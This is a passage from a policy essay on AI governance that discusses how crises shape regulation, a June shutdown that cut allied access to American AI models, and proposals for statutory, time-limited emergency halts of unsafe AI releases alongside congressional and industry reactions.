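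Crises can also produce rules without much consent. In 2008, central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to act quickly, and then wrote many of the new rules in institutions that rich countries dominated. Poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little influence over the remedy. A fast response also does not always need concentrated power. In 2017, the WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in a day, and an independent researcher stopped it from spreading by buying a domain name.

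The June shutdown was a much smaller shock, but it is a useful warning. Within three weeks, one company had made new commitments to one government, but there was no international agreement. The shutdown also gave other countries a reason to depend less on American AI. Participants at a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised in August said that many members of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. Wilkinson and colleagues think that a crisis is most likely to lead to comprehensive rules if it hurts all the major powers in similar ways. In June, by contrast, allied governments lost access because of a decision Washington made.

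The most extreme disasters may leave nobody to write rules afterwards. In the debate with Ball, Tegmark said that societies could learn to regulate fire and cars from their mistakes, but that with some technologies even one mistake is too many. Ball accepted that compensation through the courts does not work well for such risks, but thought extinction much less likely than Tegmark did.

Governments can get some public consent without losing speed if people give it in advance. A legislature could decide what evidence justifies an emergency halt, who may order one and how long it lasts. Officials could then act within hours, and the order would lapse unless independent testers confirmed the danger and the government published as much of its reasoning as it safely could. Citizens' hearings could help write such a law, but they would be too slow to use when applying it.

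Anthropic asked for something similar in June, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The company benefits from limits on what officials can do to it, but members of Congress had related complaints. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler expected more rules on frontier models but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

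Ten days before the shutdown, Trump set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share models with officials before release. Kessler said that, for now, companies know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow it. That pressure makes the scheme considerably less voluntary. A law passed by Congress would give American voters some control over how officials use those tools. People in other countries would still depend on their own governments to negotiate with Washington, even for advance notice of the next shutdown.
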